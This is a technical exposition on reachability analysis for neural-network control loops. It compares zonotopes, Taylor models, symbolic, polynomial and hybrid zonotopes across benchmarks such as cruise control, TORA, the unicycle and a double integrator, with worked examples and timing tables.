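The triangle from the first section shows how much enclosing a set in a zonotope can enlarge it. The triangle is the part of a diamond where x₁ ≥ 0, and its area is 4. One way to enclose it is to find the range of each weight and drop the inequality that relates the weights. Both weights still range over [−1, 1], so this restores the whole diamond, with area 8. Another way is to use the interval hull, the box with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 2. Its area is also 8, and it keeps no dependence between the coordinates.

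As in the braking case, Tran and colleagues replace all the stars with their interval hull at each time step. Schilling and colleagues point out that NNV also treats the plant analysis as a black box and loses many dependencies when exchanging sets with it. In the scalar plant, for example, the possible pairs (x, u) form a line segment, but the box around the separate ranges is a full square, which includes pairs that cannot occur.

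Tran and colleagues also tested NNV on a harder version of the cruise-control problem, in which the lead car brakes at −5 m/s² and the cars start only 59 to 62 m apart. They divided the lead car's initial speed, from 24 to 30 m/s, into six ranges and tested each on a model with drag and on a linear, discrete-time model without drag. In the linear model, shared weights keep the dependency exactly, as in the braking case.

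| Lead car's initial speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (s) | Nonlinear plant | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | Verified | 9.6 | Falsified | 346.6 |
| 28–29 | Verified | 9.5 | Falsified | 277.5 |
| 27–28 | Verified | 9.8 | Falsified | 289.7 |
| 26–27 | Falsified | 17.8 | Falsified | 315.6 |
| 25–26 | Falsified | 19.2 | Falsified | 305.6 |
| 24–25 | Falsified | 18.1 | Falsified | 372.0 |

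The nonlinear analysis took about 23 times as long on average. Its verdicts surprised the researchers, who suggest that the network performs worse with drag because they trained it on the linear model. But drag shifts each car's position by less than half a metre in 5 seconds, and it slows both cars. So either the three verified cases had very little margin, or the two models differed in something besides drag.

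### Taylor models and zonotopes in JuliaReach

JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial whose variables each range over [−1, 1], plus a remainder interval for the error. One with several outputs has a polynomial and an interval for each, so the remainder is a box. Schilling and colleagues give the one-dimensional example

−0.5s² + 3s + [−0.1, 0.1].

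The variable s plays the same role as a weight in a zonotope, but it can be squared or multiplied by other variables, so the set can be curved.

During a control period, the coefficients also depend on time. The polynomial

(−0.5s² + 2s)t + s

starts as s at t = 0 and becomes −0.5s² + 3s at t = 1. Substituting one time gives the set at that moment, and substituting an interval of times gives a set that covers all of them. The tool therefore needs no separate step to enclose the states between samples.

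To pass a Taylor model to the network, JuliaReach converts it into a structured zonotope. This is a zonotope with twice as many generators as dimensions, where half of the generators are parallel to the axes. The linear terms of the polynomial become ordinary generators. Interval arithmetic encloses the curved terms in a box, which the program combines with the remainder and stores in the axis-parallel generators. For example, take

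p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₁², p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 0.6s₂²,

with no remainder. Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope therefore has centre (2, 1.5) and generators

(−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3).

It is larger than the original set because the last two generators can now vary independently of s₁ and s₂.

Converting this zonotope back is exact. The first two generators become the linear terms of new polynomials and the other two become remainders:

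2 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + [−0.3, 0.3], 1.5 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + [−0.3, 0.3].

The squared terms do not come back. If JuliaReach continued with this set, it would lose some of the state's shape in every control period. Instead, it keeps the original Taylor model for the state and uses the zonotope only to compute the commands. Each period has four steps:

1. Evaluate the Taylor model at the sampling time and convert a copy into a structured zonotope.
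2. Pass the zonotope through the network with the sloping-band method from the two-neuron example.
3. Convert the resulting control set into a Taylor model and attach it to the original state model.
4. Propagate the extended system through the plant for one control period.

Every unstable neuron adds a generator to the network's output zonotope, which usually ends up with too many for an exact conversion in step 3. The program therefore first encloses the zonotope in a structured one, which can enlarge the set. In cruise control, the network outputs a single command, so the zonotope is an interval and the enclosure does not enlarge it.

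| Conversion | Effect on the set |
|---|---|
| Zonotope to star | Exact |
| Star to zonotope | Usually enlarges it |
| Taylor model to structured zonotope | Exact for linear terms and a box remainder; encloses curved terms |
| General to structured zonotope | Usually enlarges it |
| Structured zonotope to Taylor model | Exact |

An exact conversion can still lose the dependency between the network's input and its output. JuliaReach preserves the links among the state variables but gives the control set new variables, which Trapiello and colleagues note breaks this dependency. For the scalar plant, JuliaReach's method would give the wider range in the last row of the table.

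This loss does not prevent verification of the cruise control benchmark. If every command can occur with every state, the worst case is an ego car that always applies the largest command in the computed range. The proof succeeds as long as that command stays below the limit of about 0.9 m/s² calculated above. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach verified the benchmark without splitting the initial set. It used polynomials of degree one in the state variables, so even the conversion to a zonotope was exact.

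Another benchmark, in which a simple car must enter a small target box within 10 seconds, leaves less room for approximation error. The set that Schilling and colleagues computed slightly overshot one side of the box, so they divided the initial set into 24 smaller boxes and verified the property in 93 seconds. NNV ran out of memory on the same problem.

Two other tools keep an approximate formula for the command instead of only its range. Sherlock replaces the network with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. It verified the simple car without splitting but took 526 seconds, partly because it must repeat the analysis for each command. CROWN-Reach bounds the command above and below with linear functions of the state. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it then combines these bounds symbolically with the plant's Taylor models. For the scalar plant, both bounds would be −x, so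 no dependency would be lost.

### Symbolic zonotopes

Trapiello and colleagues keep the dependency while using zonotopes throughout. They use symbolic zonotopes, in which every generator has a label that identifies its weight. Adding two sets combines generators with the same label and keeps the others separate. If s₁ is a weight between −1 and 1, then s₁ − s₁ is 0, whereas subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2].

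The network analysis uses the same sloping band as DeepZ. Each unstable neuron introduces a new label for its error, and the labels of the initial state remain. The command has the form

u = c + Gs + He,

where s contains the weights of the state and e contains the new error weights. G therefore records how the command depends on the state.

The paper illustrates this with the discrete-time plant

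x(k+1) = sin(x(k)) − u(k) + 0.1w(k),

where w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The initial state is x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁. A network with two neurons gives

u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂,

and a linear enclosure of the sine gives

sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄.

Subtracting the command and writing s₅ for the disturbance gives the next state as

0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅,

which ranges over [−0.1, 0.8]. Without labels, the two coefficients of s₁ would add up to 0.62 instead of cancelling to 0.22, and the range would be [−0.5, 1.2].

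The number of labels grows with every neuron and every step. The program keeps at most 200 and replaces the least important with new, independent ones that enclose their effect. Each replacement loses some dependencies, but the program can preserve the most important ones. Labels also record only linear dependencies, so if the command is a strongly nonlinear function of the state, the nonlinear part goes into the error terms.

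Trapiello and colleagues verified cruise control in 0.095 seconds with plant steps of 0.1 seconds, and in 0.439 seconds with 5,000 steps of 0.001 seconds. These proofs apply to a discrete-time model, because the researchers replaced the differential equation with the Euler formula

x(t + r) = x(t) + r · f(x(t), u(t)).

They chose r small enough that its error should be negligible, but they did not bound that error or the motion between steps.

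The difference probably doesn't matter for a car that changes speed slowly, but it did in another of their tests, on an oscillating cart whose controller runs once a second. With Euler steps of 1 second, the model became unstable and violated its specification after three steps, whereas the method verified the specification when the steps were 0.01 seconds.

### Running times since 2019

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed an average of 305 seconds to verify the original benchmark with NNV. Two years later, Schilling and colleagues measured 1 second for JuliaReach and 4 seconds for Sherlock. They had to change the controller because Sherlock requires a ReLU on the output layer too. The changed controller does not meet the specification, so those times measure only computing the reachable sets.

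Four tools verified the benchmark in the 2026 competition, all on the same hardware. NNV did not take part.

| Tool | Time (s) | Sets for the plant | When the network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.176 | Polynomial zonotopes | Every 0.1 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.920 | Taylor models | Every 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.492 | Taylor models | Every 0.1 s |
| immrax | 0.120 | Intervals | Continuously |

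The first three times are for the same problem, but they depend on programming languages and settings as well as the methods. immrax, a tool from the Georgia Institute of Technology, solved a different problem. It does not support sample-and-hold, so its model updates the command at every instant and needs no extended system with a held input. A proof for that model does not apply to a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds. For example, on the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the other three tools verified the system with sample-and-hold, while immrax found a violation under continuous feedback.

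## An oscillating cart steered by a spinning arm: polynomial zonotopes

The cruise-control proof tolerates a lost dependency because the cars start far apart. TORA, another benchmark in the yearly competition, leaves much less room for error. A spring connects a cart to a wall, and inside the cart a motor turns an arm with a weight on it. The swinging weight pushes the cart, so a controller can damp the cart's oscillation by turning the arm at the right moments. (The name stands for "translational oscillations by a rotational actuator".) The plant is

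dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), dx₃/dt = x₄, dx₄/dt = u,

where x₁ and x₂ are the cart's position and speed, and x₃ and x₄ are the arm's angle and angular speed. The controller has three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and runs once a second. Its output minus 10 is the command u.

At the start, x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.7, x₂ between −0.7 and −0.6, x₃ between −0.4 and −0.3, and x₄ between 0.5 and 0.6. All four variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, or 20 control periods. Without the arm, the cart would swing by at most 0.99. If the arm always pushed at the worst moment, the cart would pass 2 after about 18 seconds, so a proof has to account for the arm's motion.

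### Why convex sets struggle with the cart

The spring rotates the point (x₁, x₂) around the origin by one radian, or 57 degrees, per second. If a program enclosed the set in a new box after every control period, the wrapping effect seen in the braking case would make the box over 600 times as wide after 20 periods. A zonotope or a star avoids this growth because it rotates with the point.

The arm is harder. Over one period its exact motion is

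x₃ → x₃ + x₄ + u/2, x₄ → x₄ + u,

so nothing but the controller holds it back. Suppose the network computed u = −0.5x₃ − x₄. (These coefficients are invented.) After four periods, the true ranges of the angle and the angular speed would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.01 or less. A program that stored separate ranges for the angle, the angular speed and the command would get widths of 4.8 and 4.2, which is already wider than the safe box.

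A star or a labelled zonotope would represent this invented controller's behaviour exactly, because the controller is linear. The real controller has up to 300 unstable neurons, each of which bends the relation between state and command. A convex set that encloses the possible state-command pairs must then include pairs that cannot occur, and the next period starts from this larger set. Exact stars avoid the extra pairs by splitting, but splitting over 20 periods could produce far too many sets, and the sine in the plant rules out an exact computation anyway.

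The parabola y = x² for x between −1 and 1 shows how filling in a curved set to make it convex introduces error. The curve has no area, but its convex hull has an area of 4/3 and contains the point (0, 1). If a later step computes y − x², the correct answer is 0, but the convex hull allows values up to 1.

### Sets with products of weights

A polynomial zonotope can represent this parabola exactly as x = α, y = α², with one weight α between −1 and 1. In general it has the form

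{ c + m₁(α)g₁ + … + mₕ(α)gₕ + β₁d₁ + … + β_q d_q },

where every weight lies between −1 and 1 and each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers of the α weights, such as α₁³α₂. The α weights are called dependent, since one of them can appear in several terms. Each β weight is independent and multiplies a single generator. Kochdumper and colleagues, who call the weights factors, give this example in two dimensions:

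(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

The set is not convex. It contains (0, 4), given by α₁ = −1, α₂ = 1 and β₁ = −1, and (2, 0), given by α₁ = 1 and α₂ = β₁ = −1. It does not contain their midpoint (1, 2), because every point in the set with second coordinate 2 has a first coordinate of at least 2.

A program stores the generators as the columns of a matrix and the powers as a table of whole numbers. An earlier format kept a generator for every possible product up to a chosen degree, whether or not the product was used. With 20 weights and degree 10, it needed 30,045,015 generators. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, store generators only for the products that occur. They also give each dependent weight a permanent number, which works like the labels of the symbolic zonotopes in the cruise-control case. After an operation, the program merges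 all generators that multiply the same product.

Calculations with dependent weights are exact but take more computation than those with independent weights, which usually enlarge the set. Each approximation error is therefore added as an independent generator, while the dependent generators describe the main shape of the set.

A Taylor model can be converted exactly into a polynomial zonotope, including its nonlinear terms. Its variables become dependent weights, and its remainder box becomes independent generators parallel to the axes. The independent part of a polynomial zonotope can then rotate as the plant's state evolves, whereas a Taylor model's remainder stays an axis-aligned box. Kochdumper and colleagues consider this one reason their sets grow more slowly.

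### A parabola for each neuron

To pass the set through a network, the algorithm repeats the following steps for every layer:

1. Multiply the set by the weight matrix and add the bias, which is exact.
2. Find lower and upper bounds L and U on each neuron's input.
3. Fit a quadratic g(z) to the neuron's activation function between L and U.
4. Apply g to the set of inputs.
5. Bound the difference between the activation function and g, and add it as an independent generator.
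6. If the set has too many generators, replace the smallest ones with a simpler enclosure.

A stable ReLU neuron needs no fit. For an unstable one, Kochdumper and colleagues choose the parabola that touches zero at L with zero slope and reaches U at z = U:

g(L) = 0, g′(L) = 0, g(U) = U.

The first two conditions make L a double root, so g(z) = a(z − L)². The third gives a = U/(U − L)², and therefore

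g(z) = U(z − L)²/(U − L)².

The error ReLU(z) − g(z) is quadratic on each side of zero, so its extreme values can only occur at L, 0, U or a point where its slope is zero. Checking these points gives exact bounds on the error. The minimum is always at z = 0 and equals −UL²/(U − L)². The maximum is 0 if |L| ≥ U, and (U + L)²/(4U) otherwise.

With L = −2 and U = 2, the parabola's error spans 0.5, half as much as the sloping band of an ordinary zonotope. The parabola fits badly when the neuron is almost always active. With L = −0.2 and U = 2, its error spans 0.42, while the sloping band spans only 0.18. A program can compute both enclosures and keep the one with the smaller error.

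Step 2 needs bounds for every neuron, and computing them exactly would take too long, so the algorithm estimates them. A product whose powers are all even, such as α₁², lies between 0 and 1, so the algorithm replaces its term with half the generator, plus or minus half the generator. It treats any other product as ranging from −1 to 1. In the two-dimensional example, this gives [−2, 10] for the first coordinate, whose true range is [0, 10]. Bounds that are too wide make the parabola fit less closely, but the result stays sound.

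### The two-neuron network again

Both neurons of the network worked by hand have inputs between −2 and 2, so

g(z) = (z + 2)²/8,

with an error between −0.5 and 0. Each neuron's output is then g(z) − 0.25 + 0.25β. Adding the two outputs, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, gives

u = 0.5 + x₁ + 0.25x₁² + 0.25x₂² + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂.

The two squares also produce x₁x₂ terms, which have opposite signs and cancel when the program merges equal products. The range of this set is [−0.75, 2.5]. The quick estimate replaces each 0.25x² with 0.125 ± 0.125 and gives [−1, 2.5].

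The table compares the result with those of the earlier methods on the same plant, whose next state is x₁ − 0.5u. For each set, the last column shows the largest difference between two commands allowed for the same state.

| Method | Range of u | Range of x₁ − 0.5u | Spread of u for one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | 0 |
| Triangle star | [0, 3] | [−1.5, 0] | 1 to 2 |
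| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.75, 2.5] | [−1.25, 0.375] | 1 |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | [−1.5, 0.5] | 2 |

The polynomial zonotope gives a tighter upper bound on u than the triangle star but a looser lower bound. It still includes negative commands that the network never outputs, so verifying a safety rule of the form u ≥ 0 would require the triangle star. Its total range for the next state is also slightly wider than the triangle star's. All of its bounds are tighter than the ordinary zonotope's.

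The last column matters more in a loop. For a given state, the triangle star leaves the command uncertain by 1.33 on average over the input square, and the polynomial zonotope leaves it uncertain by 1. The rest of the polynomial zonotope's range comes from the terms in x₁ and x₂, which express how the command depends on the state and can cancel in later steps. The program also computes this set using only matrix operations, not linear programs.

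Some parabolas fit the ReLU more closely than the one from the closed formula. On [−2, 2], the curve 0.5z + 0.25z² leaves an error between 0 and 0.25, half as wide as the closed formula's error, and would give a range of [−0.5, 2.5] for u. CORA can also fit a curve by regression, which minimises the average squared error at sample points. In experiments by Kochdumper and colleagues, though, the closed formula usually gave tighter output sets for ReLU networks, since a closer fit at one neuron does not guarantee a smaller output set.

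### Keeping the number of generators down

Squaring a polynomial with h terms creates up to h(h + 1)/2 new terms. The program replaces any product of weights that includes an independent weight with a new independent weight. For instance, α₁β₁ lies between −1 and 1, so a new weight can stand for it. This is sound, but it discards the new weight's dependence on α₁ and β₁.

The number of these products grows quickly. If every neuron of the TORA controller were unstable and the program never simplified the set, it would have 100 independent generators after the first layer, 6,650 after the second and over 22 million after the third.

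Order reduction prevents this. The order of a set is its number of generators divided by its dimension. When the order passes a chosen limit, the program keeps the largest generators and encloses the small ones in a box, which needs only one new independent generator per dimension. In the two-neuron example, it could keep the term x₁ and enclose all the others:

u = 0.75 + x₁ + 0.75β.

This set has two generators instead of five. Its range is [−1, 2.5], but the spread of commands for one state has grown from 1 to 1.5, and the curved terms are gone.

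Using the sloping band in some layers also saves generators, because it adds no products. On ACAS Xu, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations in the first two hidden layers and linear ones in the others. With repeated splitting of the inputs, their program verified five test cases in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds each, but nnenum was faster on four of them. They left an automatic rule for choosing between linear and quadratic approximations to later work.

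### From the network to the plant

The control set contains the weights of the state set it came from, plus new ones for the errors. To join the two, the program stacks them so that each weight multiplies both its state generator and its control generator. In the two-neuron example the joined set is

(x₁, x₂, 0.5 + x₁ + 0.25x₁² + 0.25x₂² + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂).

This is the Cartesian product with shared weights. It works as in the braking case, except that the command can now be a curved function of the state.

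The joined set is the initial set for the plant with its command held constant, as in the cruise-control case. Where linearisation stops at the tangent, CORA's method for polynomial zonotopes, conservative polynomialization, keeps one more term of the Taylor series:

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z*) + Jᵢ(z − z*) + ½(z − z*)ᵀHᵢ(z − z*) + Lᵢ(z),

where Jᵢ is the i-th row of J and Hᵢ now contains the second derivatives at the point z* itself. The remainder Lᵢ depends only on third derivatives. At the start of each time step, the program applies the quadratic term to the set in the same way as a neuron's parabola, so the plant's curvature becomes part of the set's shape. Only Lᵢ and the change in the quadratic term during the step still count as disturbances.

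TORA's only nonlinear term is 0.1 sin(x₃). If the arm's angle stays within 0.5 of the expansion point z*, linearising leaves an error of up to 0.0125, and keeping the quadratic term reduces this to about 0.002. Both errors are small compared with the safe box, so most of TORA's difficulty comes from the network and from how a tool connects it to the plant.

The plant matters more in the unicycle benchmark, the simple car that must enter a small target box within 10 seconds. With x₃ for the heading and x₄ for the speed, its position follows

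dx₁/dt = x₄ cos(x₃), dx₂/dt = x₄ sin(x₃).

Each equation multiplies two uncertain quantities. A polynomial zonotope can store the product of their weights directly, while a zonotope has to treat it as an error. The unicycle's network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and runs every 0.2 seconds.

### Timings in 2022 and 2026

Kochdumper and colleagues built the method into CORA and compared it with Sherlock and JuliaReach. They took the Sherlock and JuliaReach times from the paper by Schilling and colleagues, so the computers may have differed. In 2026 the competition ran all its tools on the same hardware. A dash means that no running time is available for that tool.

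| Benchmark | Tool | 2022 comparison (s) | 2026 competition (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | CORA | 13 | 9.0 |
| TORA | JuliaReach | 2,040 | 65.6 |
| TORA | Sherlock | 30 | – |
| TORA | CROWN-Reach | – | 2.9 |
| Unicycle | CORA | 3 | 8.0 |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 93 | 7.1 |
| Unicycle | Sherlock | 526 | – |
| Unicycle | CROWN-Reach | – | 10.5 |

In 2022, polynomial zonotopes were well ahead on both benchmarks. Kochdumper and colleagues say this is because JuliaReach loses dependencies when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes, and because Sherlock fits imprecise polynomials to the whole network.

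By 2026 most of the lead had disappeared. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach's approximation error on TORA is still hard to control, so the tool divides the initial set into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 boxes and analyses them one after another, at about 0.27 seconds each. Each box takes far less time than CORA's whole analysis, so running the boxes in parallel could remove much of the difference in total time between the two tools. CROWN-Reach, the fastest of the three, needs only 12 boxes because it divides just the cart's position and speed. Its linear bounds on the command also depend on the state, so a tool can preserve the link between state and command without polynomial zonotopes.

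Software improvements also account for part of the change. JuliaReach's time on TORA fell from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 seconds in 2026, on the same hardware, after its developers rewrote the libraries for Taylor models.

The three tools perform similarly on the unicycle. Simulations show that the car reaches the target only at the last moment, so the final reachable set must be very precise. JuliaReach divides the initial set into 21 boxes and evaluates the last Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the final time interval.

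The competition also includes two TORA controllers with smooth activation functions, sigmoid and tanh. They run every half second and must bring the cart into a target region within 5 seconds. JuliaReach verified both without splitting, in under 0.15 seconds each, while CORA took 4.7 and 2.4 seconds. These problems start from smaller sets and last a quarter as long, so the smooth functions only partly explain why they are easier. The results still show that polynomial zonotopes can be slower when a simpler set is precise enough.

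### Automatic refinement

Kochdumper and colleagues chose the degree of the polynomials by hand. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) automates the choice. The program first encloses every neuron with a straight line and an error band. If this does not prove the property, it raises the degree in one layer and tries again, until it finds a proof or reaches a limit on attempts. It never splits the set, which is an advantage in a control loop, where each set created by splitting would have to pass through the network in every period.

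To pick the layer, the program multiplies each neuron's current approximation error by its sensitivity, a derivative that measures how strongly a small change at the neuron affects the network's output. A large error has little effect if the neuron's sensitivity is low. Ladner and Althoff compared six selection methods on random sigmoid networks. On the deepest networks, this product gave the smallest output set in all ten cases.

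Raising the degree for a whole layer at once usually works better than raising it for single neurons. The highest degree in a layer determines how many generators the layer produces, so the other neurons can use the same degree without adding more generators.

Higher degrees also make the quick estimate of the bounds worse. For the set α₁ − α₁α₂², the true range is [−1, 1], but the estimate bounds the two terms separately and gives [−2, 2]. The program therefore keeps the bounds from all earlier attempts and uses the tightest. The first attempt uses only straight lines, so the estimate is exact for its sets.

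A limit on the number of generators restricts how far refinement can go. To end with at most a million generators, the program must reduce the set to about 1,000 before applying a quadratic, and to about 16 before applying a polynomial of degree five. At some point this reduction loses more precision than the more accurate polynomial gains, and the set can then grow out of control. Ladner and Althoff prove that the computed set converges to the true one, but only if the number of generators has no limit.

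The control-loop test used a quadrotor with a sigmoid controller that must settle at a target height within 5 seconds. When the program approximated every activation function with a straight line, the reachable sets became very large after a few steps, and it returned "unknown" after 15 seconds. Refining the first hidden layer once was enough to produce a proof in 296 seconds. POLAR, a tool based on Taylor models, took 1,533 seconds. The program refined the network only for the initial set and reused the same polynomial degrees in every later control period.

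Refinement helps most with sigmoid and tanh, because low-degree polynomials approximate smooth curves well. A ReLU has a corner at zero that no polynomial can match exactly, so the approximation error shrinks slowly as the degree rises.

### Chebyshev instead of Taylor polynomials

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, keep the polynomial zonotopes but replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev interpolants. A Taylor polynomial matches a function and its derivatives at one point, so it is very accurate near that point but may be useless further away. A Chebyshev interpolant matches the function at several points spread across the whole range.

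The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is smooth for all real z, but it has singular points at ±πi, where its denominator is zero. Its Taylor series around zero therefore converges only within a distance of π. On the range from −4 to 4, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is off by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044. Raising the degree increases the Taylor error and reduces the Chebyshev error. Steeper sigmoids have singular points closer to the real line, so their Taylor polynomials fail on even narrower ranges.

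For TORA's smooth controllers at the published initial sets, however, Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials gave sets that agreed to eight digits. Xie and Alanwar then enlarged the initial set until the computation broke down within ten control periods. With the sigmoid controller, this happened at 76 times the published size for Taylor polynomials of degree four and 102 times for Chebyshev polynomials. With the tanh controller, it happened at 108 and 181 times. A safety proof can fail at much smaller sizes. For a safe box from −2 to 2, the two methods could verify equally large initial sets, because the cart's real motion reached the edge of the box before either computation broke down.

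The change does not help with the ReLU controller that makes TORA hard. Xie and Alanwar measured no difference on a ReLU controller in a closed loop, and the Chebyshev version did slightly worse on single ReLU layers. CORA might also gain less than these comparisons suggest, since it can already fit sigmoid and tanh neurons by regression over the whole range, which Kochdumper and colleagues found usually works better than a Taylor polynomial.

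The size of the advantage also depended on how carefully the researchers bounded the Taylor error. In their first experiments on smaller control loops, Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as large as Taylor polynomials did. After the researchers tightened the Taylor bounds, the factor fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. All these proofs apply to a discrete-time model that advances the plant with a Runge–Kutta formula, a standard numerical integration rule. Xie and Alanwar expect that formula's error to be far smaller than the other errors, but their sets do not account for it or for the motion between steps.

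## A linear system followed exactly in one set: hybrid zonotopes

The exact method used in the braking case needs a separate star for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. A hybrid zonotope stores all the patterns in one set, using extra weights that can only be −1 or 1.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, tested this on a double integrator, a simple model of an object pushed along a line. Its position p and velocity v follow

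p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + 0.5u(k), v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k),

where a ReLU network chooses the acceleration u at every step.

### Weights with two values

A hybrid zonotope has the form

{ c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₚgₚ + b₁h₁ + … + b_q h_q : Aξ + Bb = d },

where each ξ lies between −1 and 1 and each b is either −1 or 1. The vectors gᵢ are continuous generators and the vectors hⱼ are binary generators. Fixing every b leaves a constrained zonotope, which is a polytope. A set with q binary weights is therefore a union of up to 2^q polytopes.

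Zhang and Xu's initial set is

p = 2.5 + 0.25b₀ + 0.2s₁, v = 0.2s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are continuous weights. The binary weight b₀ chooses between two boxes, one with p from 2.05 to 2.45 and the other with p from 2.55 to 2.95. A single star would have to fill the gap between them.

### One neuron, then a network

The graph of a ReLU neuron consists of two line segments, so one binary weight can select the segment. For an input z between −2 and 2, the pairs (z, y) with y = ReLU(z) are

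z = 1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ − b, y = 1 − ξ₂,

with ξ₁ + ξ₃ + b = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − b = 1.

If b = 1, the second equality forces ξ₂ = 1, so y = 0 and z ranges from −2 to 0. If b = −1, the first equality forces ξ₁ = 1, so y = z and both range from 0 to 2. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) gives the formula for any input range that includes zero. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) derives a similar formula from three zonotopes.

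Connecting the neuron to a network takes one more equality, which sets z equal to the weighted sum from the previous layer. Each neuron adds four continuous weights, one binary weight and three equalities. The two-neuron network worked by hand becomes a set with ten continuous weights, two binary weights and six equalities. The four settings of its binary weights correspond to the four stars in the hand-worked example. *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox, builds these sets automatically.

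### Two steps of the double integrator

To follow the calculation in numbers, replace the trained network with the invented controller

u = −ReLU(p + v − 2),

which brakes if the object would otherwise pass position 2 at the next step. Its neuron receives values between −0.15 and 1.15, so the formula above applies. The equality that connects it to the state is

0.5 + 0.25b₀ + 0.2s₁ + 0.2s₂ = 1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ − b₁,

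and the command is u = ξ₂ − 1. Substituting this into the plant gives

p(1) = 2 + 0.25b₀ + 0.2s₁ + 0.2s₂ + 0.5ξ₂, v(1) = −1 + 0.2s₂ + ξ₂.

The state and the command share their weights, so the program keeps the dependency between them, as it does with stars. The second step repeats the calculation with a new copy of the neuron.

| Step | Continuous weights | Binary weights | Equalities | Non-empty polytopes |
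|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The three binary weights have eight settings, but only four can occur. For example, the neuron is always active in the first step if the object starts in the right-hand box.

After two steps, the velocity is between −0.95 and −0.55 if the object started in the right-hand box, and between −0.45 and −0.05 if it started in the left-hand box. Suppose velocities from −0.52 to −0.48 are unsafe. We can use the hybrid zonotope to prove that the object avoids them, but any convex set that contains both groups of states also contains unsafe states.

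### The mixed-integer program

A list of four stars would describe this small example just as well. With 15 neurons and five steps, however, a hybrid zonotope gains 75 binary weights, while the number of stars could in principle reach 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². The hybrid zonotope is so compact because it is built without first checking which settings of the binary weights are possible.

The safety check does that work. It intersects the reachable set with the unsafe set by adding one equality per state variable, then searches for weights that satisfy all the equalities. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only certain values. Zhang and Xu minimise the largest absolute value among the continuous weights. If the minimum is above 1, the intersection is empty and the system is safe at that step.

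A solver usually starts by letting every binary weight vary between −1 and 1. If no solution exists, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver fixes one binary weight, first at −1 and then at 1, and tries again, much as nnenum splits a star only where its proof fails. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, and according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, hybrid zonotopes only work for small networks so far because these programs are difficult to solve.

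Zhang and Xu's original encoding grew much faster than the one above. At each unstable neuron, it split the set in two and took the union of the halves. The union duplicated all the weights and added a binary weight to choose between the copies. A set that starts with no binary weights would have 1,023 after ten unstable neurons, compared with ten in the 2023 encoding.

Even so, Zhang and Xu found that the original encoding was faster than a list of constrained zonotopes over two steps of the double integrator. The last column shows how much larger each method's final set was than the exact set, as a fraction of the exact set's size.

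| Method | Time (s) | Excess size |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.146 | 0 |
| List of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
| Linear programs | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Linear programs, initial set divided | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Semidefinite programs | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Semidefinite programs, initial set divided | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

They also checked the sets against a star-shaped unsafe region. The mixed-integer programs took 0.016 seconds, and the linear programs for the list of constrained zonotopes took 0.063 seconds with a different solver. Two steps are too few to show how either method performs with many binary weights.

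### When the set stops being exact

The result is exact for a ReLU network and a linear, discrete-time plant if the assumed range of every neuron's input is wide enough, a condition that *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) also states. If the range is too narrow, the equalities have no solution for some states, and the set omits those states. In the two-neuron network, assuming inputs between −1 and 1 instead of −2 and 2 would remove half of the input square, and a safety proof would not cover the missing half.

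A very wide range avoids this problem but can create a numerical one. Zhang and colleagues assumed inputs between −400 and 400. Solvers typically accept a binary variable that is slightly off, for instance by one part in 100,000 of its range, and with this input range such an error could change a neuron's output by 0.004.

The set also stops being exact when a program simplifies it. One simplification lets a binary weight take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the neuron's graph into the triangle from the two-neuron case. With the 2023 encoding, relaxing both neurons of that network this way gives an upper bound of 3 on u, the same as the triangle star. The original encoding gives the correct bound of 2.

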